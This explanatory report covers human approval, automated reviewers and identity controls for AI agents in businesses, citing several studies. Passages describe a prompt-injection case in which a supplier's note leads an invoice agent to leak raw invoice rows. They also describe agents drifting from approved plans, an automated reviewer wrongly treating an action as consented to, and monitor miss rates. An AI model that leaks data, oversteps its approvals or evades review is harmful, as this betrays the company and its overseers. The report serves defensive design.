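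Refusing unanswered requests works only if each request has a deadline. Boksic quotes SAFR's complaint that escalation today is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Suppose the agent asks on Friday at 5 p.m. to pay an $8,000 invoice. The company could send the request to a second approver on Monday at 10 a.m. and refuse the payment if nobody has answered by noon. If the supplier charges 1% for late payment, the delay costs $80, while paying an invoice that should have been rejected could lose the company $8,000. The log should record that nobody answered, because a manager who sees only "denied" may think someone reviewed and rejected the invoice.

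An approval should also expire, and it should cover only what the approver saw. If the clerk approves $8,000 to one account and someone changes the account number an hour later, the old approval shouldn't release the money. To prevent that, the system can tie each approval to the exact invoice, amount and account, and let the agent use it only once.

Stopping an agent to wait for approval can cause harm. If the agent stops after recording a payment in the ledger but before sending it, the books will be wrong. The company can avoid this by getting approval before either step begins. Waiting can also let damage continue. If an agent detects at night that a thief is using a customer's card, but can't act until a supervisor is awake, the thief can keep using the card until morning. The company should decide in advance on a modest action the agent may take alone, such as blocking the card overnight,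 while closing the customer's account would still require a person's approval.

### What coding and consumer agents ask by default

Most companies buy agents that come with approval settings, and many users never change them. IMDA describes the defaults of CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent makes and its own engineers use.

| What CodeBuddy wants to do | Default |
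| --- | --- |
| Read or list files | Runs freely |
| Edit files | Asks; an approval lasts for that session |
| Run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | Asks; an approval is permanent for that project or command |
| Make network requests | Asks |
| Use external tools | Follows rules that allow, ask or deny; a newly connected tool server needs a trust check |

Users and organisations can adjust the default for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for prototypes that contain no live passwords, and stricter ones where the agent can reach secrets or production systems. An agent that reads without approval can pick up a stored password, or malicious instructions in a file, before its first approval request.

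Permanent approvals for shell commands carry the most risk, because a command that is harmless in one form may be dangerous in another. In Tencent's example, a developer approves a command that fetches documentation from a website. A later command begins the same way but includes a second instruction that writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can detect that the new command looks suspicious and request approval again, but this safeguard only helps when the detection works.

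CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. For example, it describes a command that makes a compressed backup of a database as a "read-only operation" that won't modify the original. That is true of the database, but the command also creates a file with a full copy of the data, and it would overwrite a backup made earlier the same day. A user who relied on the words "read-only" might not ask who can open the new file. For sensitive data, the request should also state what the command creates or overwrites and who will have access to it.

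Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had almost the same defaults, according to its 2025 documentation. It read files without approval, asked before editing them, and could save approval of a shell command permanently for a project.

Developers of consumer agents tend to choose which actions need approval by consequence instead of by type of tool. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to ask before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. Some tasks, such as sending email, required the user to watch. These categories match what users care about better than "shell command" does, since a shell command can list a folder or erase it. But an approval rule that exists only in the model's training fails if the model doesn't recognise that an action is a purchase. A payment service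 can prevent that failure by refusing any charge the user hasn't confirmed. A company comparing products should therefore check which approval rules still work if the model makes a mistake.

### Approving each action or approving a plan

A person can approve an agent's actions one at a time or approve a plan for the whole job. Suppose the invoice agent has 40 invoices to pay, totalling $62,000, and each takes five steps. Approving every step would mean answering 200 requests, which would take the clerk 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. With so many similar requests, the clerk is also more likely to click carelessly. Approving the plan would mean reading one list of 40 payments, which might take 20 minutes.

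The list can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in separate requests. A clerk who sees six invoices from different suppliers with the same account number will probably investigate, but might miss the connection if the requests arrived one at a time over two days. IMDA suggests letting people edit a complex plan before the agent starts, which is often more useful than only letting them approve or reject the whole plan. The clerk could then remove the six invoices and approve the other 34.

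IMDA notes that agents can drift from an earlier plan or create one that contradicts what the user wanted. Approving a plan is therefore safe only if the system limits the agent to the approved actions. After the clerk approves the 34 payments, the system should release only payments that match the list exactly. If a supplier corrects an invoice from $1,200 to $1,350, that payment goes back to the clerk.

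Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, uses a similar arrangement for its own payroll, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept, and a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, equal to total base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them. The director doesn't need to approve each salary, but a ceiling on the total would not reveal that the agent had paid one employee too much and another too little.

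Approving a whole plan at the start works less well when an important fact emerges only partway through. Suppose an engineer approves a coding agent's plan to copy customer records into a new database, test it and delete the old one. The deletion is safe only if the copying succeeded, so the engineer should approve it separately, after the agent has finished copying and the system has counted the records in both databases. If the old database has 12,000 records and the new one has 11,640, the engineer can refuse the deletion before the missing 360 are lost.

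## Testing whether human approval catches errors

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions doesn't protect a company if that person approves whatever appears on the screen. The company can check for this by testing its approvers and counting how many bad requests they stop.

Approvers tend to miss errors for two reasons. Automation bias means trusting a system because it is usually right. Approval fatigue means no longer paying close attention after answering too many requests. A clerk with automation bias may read an odd invoice and accept the agent's explanation for it, while a tired clerk doesn't read it. Sending fewer requests reduces fatigue but may not reduce automation bias.

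The problem is older than AI agents. In 2018 a self-driving test car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports that the car had driven itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

### How users respond to permission prompts

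Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show whether users check the prompts, since most are probably for safe, routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 13.6% rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

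The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own code. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer. Careful employees would probably do better than 13.6%, but the drop after 50 prompts is what approval fatigue would produce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI search company Perplexity also calls approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

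Many users stop approving individual actions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of Anthropic research on millions of interactions, reports that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in over 40%, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may just reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste (text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Stepping in also works only if the action is slow enough to interrupt, so it can't stop a payment that the bank has already sent.

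### What an approver needs

An approver needs relevant information, expertise, enough time and real power to refuse.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that shows the effect of information most clearly. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what the user asked for and where the file's contents came from.

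Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 decisions each, with half of the requests unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
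| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last screen's advantage over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the true difference could be as large as 19.7 or could slightly favour the log. The shortest screen did worst, so a company following IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short should do so by organising the facts, while keeping the ones that reveal the error.

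A clearer interface can also make people too confident. In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people checked answers from an agent that browses the web. A new interface listed the task's requirements, marked each as met or not, and linked it to the evidence. People found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface.

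The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers wrote them by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement got a check mark whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by building their summaries from a separate record of what the agent's tools had done. An invoice company should do the same, and show the clerk the account number in the supplier file rather than the agent's statement that the numbers match.

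In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), expertise and time mattered when 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

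Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that knowing the work matters more for an approver than knowing the tool. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went to repairing it.

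Most participants checked the code, but often in ways that could not expose the problem. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. IMDA recommends training overseers to recognise common failures, and this result suggests the training should include specific tests. For example, it is more useful to tell a clerk to call the supplier if the account number has changed than just to check the invoice carefully.

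Real power to refuse is harder to test. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, gives some evidence from an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

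The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They slightly favoured women without AI but discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. Yet even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

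In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 people, participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. A company that wants its approvers to refuse bad requests therefore has to tell them which requests to refuse, and must not penalise them for the resulting delay.

### The arithmetic of review

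Suppose a company's agents send 2,000 approval requests a day and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each. That takes 16.7 hours, more than two people could do in a full working day without a break. If 1 request in 500 is harmful, reviewers see four harmful requests a day. Reviewers who catch 60% of them let 1.6 through a day, or 400 harmful actions over 250 working days. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 3.5 a day would get through.

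The company could instead use the same hours to review 200 requests for five minutes each, and let the other 1,800 go ahead within strict limits. Five minutes is long enough to open the supplier's file or make a phone call, so suppose the catch rate rises to 85%. The result then depends on how well the company chooses the 200.

| | Review everything | Choose 200 well | Choose 200 badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
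| Time per request | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total time a day | 16.7 hours | 16.7 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Harmful requests among those reviewed | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Share of those caught | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Harmful actions that go through a day | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

With a good selection, harmful actions fall by over 40%. Reviewers need to catch only two-thirds of the harmful requests they see to do better than before. With the bad selection, even perfect reviewers would do worse than before, because two harmful requests a day would never reach them.

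The company can check its selection of actions for review by having someone examine a random 50 of the 1,800 unreviewed actions each day. A harmful action will turn up about once every 18 working days if the selection is bad, and about once every 90 if it is good. This check takes several months to produce a clear result, so the company should also trace every complaint and loss back to the action that caused it and see whether anyone reviewed that action.

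When reviewers see fewer requests, they also block fewer legitimate actions by mistake. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people using the best screen refused 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, reviewers would block about 280 legitimate actions a day if they reviewed everything, and about 28 if they reviewed 200 requests. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer, because half of the experiment's requests were unsafe, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious.

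Two agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 2,000 tasks a day, that is a difference of 192 reviews a day. A company choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how accurate it is.

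### Three ambiguous measures

Besides response times and the override rate (how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals), IMDA suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. All three measures are easy to collect, but the results of each have more than one possible explanation.

A low override rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer is careless. If 1 request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects only 0.2% of requests, barely more than a reviewer who approves everything. A high rate isn't necessarily good either, because people may override an AI for the wrong reasons. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

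A short response time can mean that the reviewer is tired or too trusting, or that the screen is well designed. The reviewers who saw a summary of the consequence were faster than those who read the full log, and they approved fewer unsafe requests. Long times are just as unclear, since a request may stay open while the reviewer is at lunch. Measuring attention by typing and clicking could be even more misleading, because a reviewer who does neither may be reading or thinking. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it.

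A reviewer whose rejection rate differs from the others' may be careless, may have received harder cases, or may be the only one who reads the requests. If nine clerks reject 0.1% of payments and the tenth rejects 3%, the company should look at the payments before correcting the tenth clerk. Assigning requests at random makes the comparison fairer because each clerk then gets a similar mix.

### Planting known bad requests

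A company can answer most of these questions by planting requests it knows are bad and counting how many the reviewers reject. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 real requests and reject 20 of them, all correctly, so their override rates are identical. The company also gives each team 100 planted requests.

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real requests rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Planted requests caught | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
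| Estimated harmful requests received | 22 | 200 |
| Estimated harmful requests approved | 2 | 180 |

The estimate is the number of harmful requests a team rejected divided by its catch rate. Both teams rejected 20. Team A caught about 90% of the harmful requests it received, so it received about 22. Team B caught only about 10%, so it received about 200. Team A has a good agent and careful reviewers, while Team B has neither.

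The estimate holds only if the planted requests are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Anthropic's testers saw a command that a reader could recognise as dangerous without any context. A company that plants only requests like that will not learn whether its reviewers would notice raw invoice rows in a file for the auditor. It should base some of its tests on its own past errors and near misses, including ones that developed over several steps.

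The test should also include unusual but legitimate requests, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every bad one. For example, a genuine invoice for twice the normal amount, with a matching signed order, tests whether the reviewer looks at the order.

A catch rate based on a small number of tests can be misleading. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted requests, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94% (at 95% confidence). Twenty tests are enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but not to rank reviewers. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. A company that adds two planted requests to a reviewer's daily 200 would need 50 working days to reach 100, so it will usually have a useful catch rate for the team before it has one for each reviewer.

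A planted request must never be carried out, even if a reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not run when a tester approved it. The invoice company could give each planted request a mark that reviewers can't see and have the payment checkpoint block any marked request, whatever the clerk decides.

Testing can change what it measures, because a reviewer who has just found a planted error may look harder at the next request. Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result is still a reason to spread planted requests out, since a burst of them would make reviewers look better at catching errors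 than they normally are.

Showing reviewers their results may help for longer. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

If the catch rate stays low, the company can send reviewers fewer requests and better information, then test again. If the rate is still low, the company should score the use case as if nobody reviewed it, which may mean removing the agent's permission to take the action. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

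### Automated reviewers

A second AI model can check an agent's actions without getting tired. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode", which uses such a reviewer, the default in Claude Code for several subscription types. Routine actions such as reading files go ahead without a check, and the reviewer examines riskier ones before they run. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

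Anthropic and Hossain and colleagues have published miss rates for their automated reviewers.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
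| Auto mode, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% before changes |
| Hossain and colleagues' monitor | 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's rules | 10.8% |

These rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is best. The 17% is the most relevant to ordinary mistakes because the actions were real, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

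The earlier version also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by mistake. If the company with 2,000 requests a day used a reviewer with these rates, it would wrongly block about eight harmless actions a day, stop 3.3 of the four harmful ones and miss 0.7. A person would then check about 11 blocked actions instead of 2,000 requests, and could spend more than half an hour on each within a working day.

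Having people glance at everything the automated reviewer checks would add little. In the test with 1,053 people, the reviewer stopped 937 of the dangerous commands, and the participants stopped only six that it had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People add more when they can find out something the model can't, for instance by phoning a supplier.

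Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

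The company should also test automated reviewers with planted errors. If the same model powers both the agent and the reviewer, both may misread an invoice in the same way. An update to the reviewer can change its miss rate, so the company should repeat the tests after each update.

### Whether approval mainly shifts blame

Critics of human approval argue that it protects the company more than anyone else, because it provides a person to blame when something goes wrong. After a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but Uber faced no criminal charges. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability". Dissanayake and colleagues argue that leaving the final approval to users is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible,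 because they may not understand the work well enough to judge it.

Similarly, the reviewers of 2,000 requests a day would have their names on 400 harmful approvals a year, although someone else decided to give them 30 seconds for each request.

The counterargument is that review works when companies design it well. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better information cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people could watch an agent use deliberately manipulative web pages and approve or veto its actions. This supervision helped them avoid manipulation, though it also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

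The reply is convincing for some kinds of review, but a company that has never measured its own reviewers' performance can't rely on it. The reviewers in the best experimental condition still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had volunteered for a 20-minute session in which half of the requests were unsafe. An employee in the sixth hour of a shift, who hasn't seen an unsafe request for days, will probably do worse. If such an employee catches one in seven of the unsafe requests planted as a test, and the company changes nothing, the critics are right about that company.

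A company can assign blame for a bad payment more fairly if it logs the approver's name along with how many requests the approver had that day, what the screen displayed, the team's latest catch rate and which manager set the workload. Investigators can then examine the manager's decisions as well as the approver's.

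## Identifying an agent that runs without a human

When nobody approves a payment, the log has to identify the agent instead of an approver, reliably enough that the company can tell the agent from other agents and from employees. Most login methods can't do this because their designers assumed a person would be present.

### Logins designed for people

An agent that starts by itself has to read its password from somewhere, usually a file. Anyone who can open that file can log in as the agent. NIST reports that people often leave such secrets unprotected in configuration files and logs.

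A one-time code adds protection because it shows that whoever is logging in also has a particular phone. For an agent to use codes unattended, the company has to store the secret that generates them where the agent can read it, probably next to the password, where a thief who found one would also find the other.

A face check shows that a living person is in front of a camera. If an agent sends a payment at 2 a.m., an employee would have to get up to pass the check, or pass it at 6 p.m. and leave the session open for the agent. The earlier check would show who was at the desk at 6 p.m., but it wouldn't show who or what sent the payment.

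Websites can't rely on puzzles to tell agents from people. Biometric Update's *AI agents change the identity security question* describes a video of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passing all 48 levels of a game based on CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to check that a user is human.

The easy alternative is to let the agent use an employee's login, which NIST says has quickly become common. The log then can't show whether the employee or the agent acted. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds that the log also can't show whether the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

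A shared login is also awkward to manage. The company can't switch off the agent without locking out the clerk. When the clerk leaves, closing the account stops the agent, so someone may keep a former employee's account open.

The same thing can happen without anyone handing over a password, because an agent that an employee installs on a work laptop may run under that employee's account. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. It also warns that an agent may ask the user for a password partway through a task. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns developers against using its question feature for sensitive information.

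### What a proper identity needs

IMDA recommends that every agent have an identity that is:

- unique and cryptographically verifiable
- tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department that is accountable for it
- marked with the capacity in which the agent acts, such as independently or for a particular user
- issued and tracked by a central system, along with the agent's permissions

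"Cryptographically verifiable" means the agent can prove its identity without revealing a secret. The agent signs messages with a private key, and other systems check the signatures with the matching public key. If it used a password instead, it would have to send that secret every time it logged in.

Uniqueness matters most when a company runs several copies of an agent. If 20 copies all log in under one name, the company can't tell from the login which one made a bad payment, and it may have to stop all 20. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or should last only for a task. A company could do both by giving the agent a permanent name and assigning a separate number to each copy and each run.

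IMDA's list of possible owners is probably too broad. A supervising agent can't be held accountable for a loss, so the chain of owners should end with a person. Although a department can be held accountable, an engineer who finds a problem at night needs to know which person to call.

The catalogue entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Detail | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Invoice agent, with a number for each copy and run |
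| Owner | Head of accounts payable; the finance manager is deputy |
| Capacity | Acts in its own name, never for individual users |
| Permissions | Reads the invoice mailbox, purchase orders and warehouse records; writes to the ledger; requests payments up to $5,000 |
| Software | Version 3.2 |
| Expiry | 31 December, unless the owner renews it |

A catalogue that teams fill in voluntarily will miss any agent that nobody reports, so it helps if the central system also issues the identities. If the payment system accepts only those identities, an unlisted agent can't pay anyone.

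Removing an agent is harder when it has accounts in several systems. An engineer might delete the invoice agent from the catalogue but forget its account in the warehouse system. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard that lets a company create, update and remove an identity across all its systems automatically.

### An overnight payment, step by step

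Suppose the invoice agent starts at 2 a.m. to pay a packaging supplier $1,800. The company uses SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for giving identities to software, and SPIRE, a program that implements it. The company also uses OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access.

The first step is attestation, which establishes what software is running. The agent starts without any password or key and requests an identity from a SPIRE service on the same machine. The service uses the operating system, rather than the agent's own claims, to identify which program made the request and which account it runs under. The company can also have the service check the program's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program's files that changes if anyone alters them. SPIRE has already verified the machine, for instance through a signed statement from the cloud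 provider, so a copy of the agent on a stranger's laptop would not receive an identity.

If the answers match the entry the company registered for the invoice agent, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate with the agent's name and public key. The company's identity server signs the certificate, and the agent receives it with the matching private key. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires.

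The certificate shows which agent this is but doesn't permit it to pay anyone. For that, the agent presents the certificate to an OAuth authorisation server and requests an access token. The server looks up what the invoice agent may do and returns a signed token that states:

- the agent's name
- the one system that should accept the token, which is the company's payment checkpoint
- the permitted action, a payment of up to $1,800 to the packaging supplier's account on file
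- the expiry time, 2:05 a.m.

Traditional OAuth tokens carry broad labels such as "payments", which would allow far more than this. NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions.

The agent then sends its payment request and the token to the checkpoint, which holds the bank login. The checkpoint verifies the signature, confirms that the token is meant for it and hasn't expired, and checks that the payment matches the permitted action. It still applies the company's approval rules, such as the weekly limit for each account, because a valid token doesn't override them.

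An ordinary token works for anyone who has it. If the agent accidentally writes its token to a log, a thief who reads the log before 2:05 could use it. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) makes the agent sign each request with its private key. The checkpoint rejects any request without the right signature, so the thief can't use the token alone. NIST says DPoP can reduce many of these risks. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

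Expiry limits the damage when a credential is stolen. If a company replaces a fixed key once a year, a thief who steals it on a random day can use it for six months on average. A stolen token that expires five minutes after it is issued can be used for at most five minutes.

But expiry may be too slow if the agent itself misbehaves. Suppose an engineer notices a problem at 2:10 and removes the agent's entry from SPIRE. The agent can't renew its certificate, but the one it has is valid until 3:00, so it can keep getting five-minute tokens and making payments until almost 3:05. If the engineer also sets the authorisation server to refuse the agent new tokens, its payments stop by 2:15. To stop them immediately, the checkpoint has to block the agent too.

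Disconnecting the agent's machine may not be enough, because an agent can have work under way in several connected services. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents raised this problem in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report lists revoking credentials among the areas that need more attention. A company should practise switching off an agent and time how long it takes for every system to block its access.

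### Acting in its own name or for a user

The invoice agent acts in its own name because it pays invoices according to company policy, without an employee requesting each payment. Other agents act for a named user. If a finance manager asks a reporting agent how much the company spent on packaging, the agent should have access only to data the manager is allowed to see.

OAuth token exchange, a 2020 standard (RFC 8693), can record both the manager and the reporting agent in one token. The manager logs in and receives a token. The agent sends this token and one identifying itself to the authorisation server. The server returns a new token that lists the manager as the "subject", the party the agent acts for, and the agent as the "actor", the party doing the work.

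| How the agent gets access | Subject in the log | Actor in the log | What an investigator can tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrows the manager's login | Manager | None | Somebody or something used the manager's account |
| Acts in its own name | Agent | None | The agent acted under its own permissions |
| Exchanges tokens and names both parties | Manager | Agent | The agent acted for the manager |

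Using the standard doesn't guarantee the third result. RFC 8693 also allows what it calls impersonation, where the new token names only the manager. The receiving system can't tell that an agent was involved, just as with a borrowed login. The company should therefore set its server to refuse any agent's exchange that leaves out the actor. It should also check what the receiving systems record, because older ones may log only the subject.

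Even a token that names both parties doesn't show that the manager asked for this report. The manager may log in at 9 a.m., and the agent may use the resulting token at 4 p.m. for something the manager never mentioned. To prove what the manager agreed to, the company needs a record of the specific action, such as a signed mandate for a purchase.

### Users with different permissions

IMDA warns that current authentication systems, which are typically built around one individual, have difficulty when an agent serves several people with different permissions. Suppose a personnel director, who may read salaries, shares an assistant with a junior analyst, who may not. If the company gives the assistant one login with access to everything either of them needs, the analyst can ask for a colleague's salary and get it. Security specialists call such an assistant a "confused deputy", meaning a program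 that can be led to misuse its access by someone who has less.

The remedy is to allow only what both the assistant and the person asking may do.

| Data | Assistant may read | Analyst may read | Assistant may read for the analyst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salaries | Yes | No | No |
| Unpublished accounts | No | Yes | No |

Token exchange gives the receiving system both names, but the company must still ensure that something compares their permissions. A token also has only one subject, and Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several parties in one task. If the assistant prepares a budget from the director's salary data and the analyst's sales forecasts, it needs a separate token for each person and must use the right one at each step.

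These checks apply only when the assistant looks something up, not when it repeats something from memory. If it looks up salaries for the director and remembers them, it could later tell the analyst without another lookup, so it needs a separate memory for each user. A shared chat channel causes a similar problem, because the analyst can read answers to the director's questions. The simplest solution there is to give the assistant only data that everyone in the channel may see.

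An agent can also combine permitted facts into something the user shouldn't know. Booth and colleagues ask how a system could determine whether a user is authorised to see the combined answer. Suppose the analyst is allowed to see every team's headcount and monthly payroll. One team grows from eight people in March to nine in April, and its payroll rises from $61,000 to $70,000. If nobody else's pay changed, the new colleague earns $9,000 a month. The analyst could do this subtraction by hand, but the assistant can do it for every team in seconds. Access rules for each figure don't prevent this inference, so the company may have to withhold the payroll totals or publish them less often.

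### Agents that create other agents

Some agents split a job among sub-agents, which they start as needed and which may exist for only a few minutes. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority normally be non-transferable. A sub-agent should therefore get its own token from the authorisation server instead of a copy of its parent's.

Suppose the invoice agent has 12 invoices totalling $18,600 to pay one night. It starts one sub-agent to search the suppliers' emails for missing order numbers and another to send the payments.

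| Who | Authority | Until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance manager | Approves payments up to $10,000 | The manager changes jobs |
| Invoice agent | Pays matched invoices up to $5,000 each; reads the mailbox | 31 December |
| Payment sub-agent | Sends the 12 listed payments | 2:30 a.m. |
| Email sub-agent | Reads emails from those suppliers; can't pay | 2:30 a.m. |

The email sub-agent reads text from outside the company, so it is the most exposed to an attacker's instructions. If it had a copy of the invoice agent's token, one malicious email could lead to a payment. With its own token, it can at worst report something false, such as a wrong order number, and the check against the purchase order should catch the error.

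Letting only one sub-agent make payments reduces risk more when there are more sub-agents. If an attacker has a 1% chance each month of taking control of each of ten sub-agents, and these chances are independent, the chance of taking over at least one is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). That is the company's monthly risk of a fraudulent payment if all ten can pay. If only one can pay, the risk is 1%.

Total authority can grow even when each token grants less than the one before it. Suppose the invoice agent may send a supplier $5,000 a week, and it starts four sub-agents that may each send that supplier $4,000 a week. Together, the sub-agents can send $16,000, so they need to share one running total, as copies of an agent do.

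Token exchange can record the whole chain. The payment sub-agent's token names it as the current actor and lists the invoice agent as an earlier one. But RFC 8693 requires receiving systems to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow an action. It doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last, so the company has to configure the authorisation server to refuse a sub-agent any permission that its parent lacks. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry details of the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents and help reduce authority at each handover.

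Blocking an agent also has to block the sub-agents below it in the chain. If the engineer blocks the invoice agent at 2:10, its sub-agents' tokens remain valid until 2:30 unless the server has recorded which agent started each sub-agent and the checkpoint verifies each token with the server before accepting it.

### NIST's project

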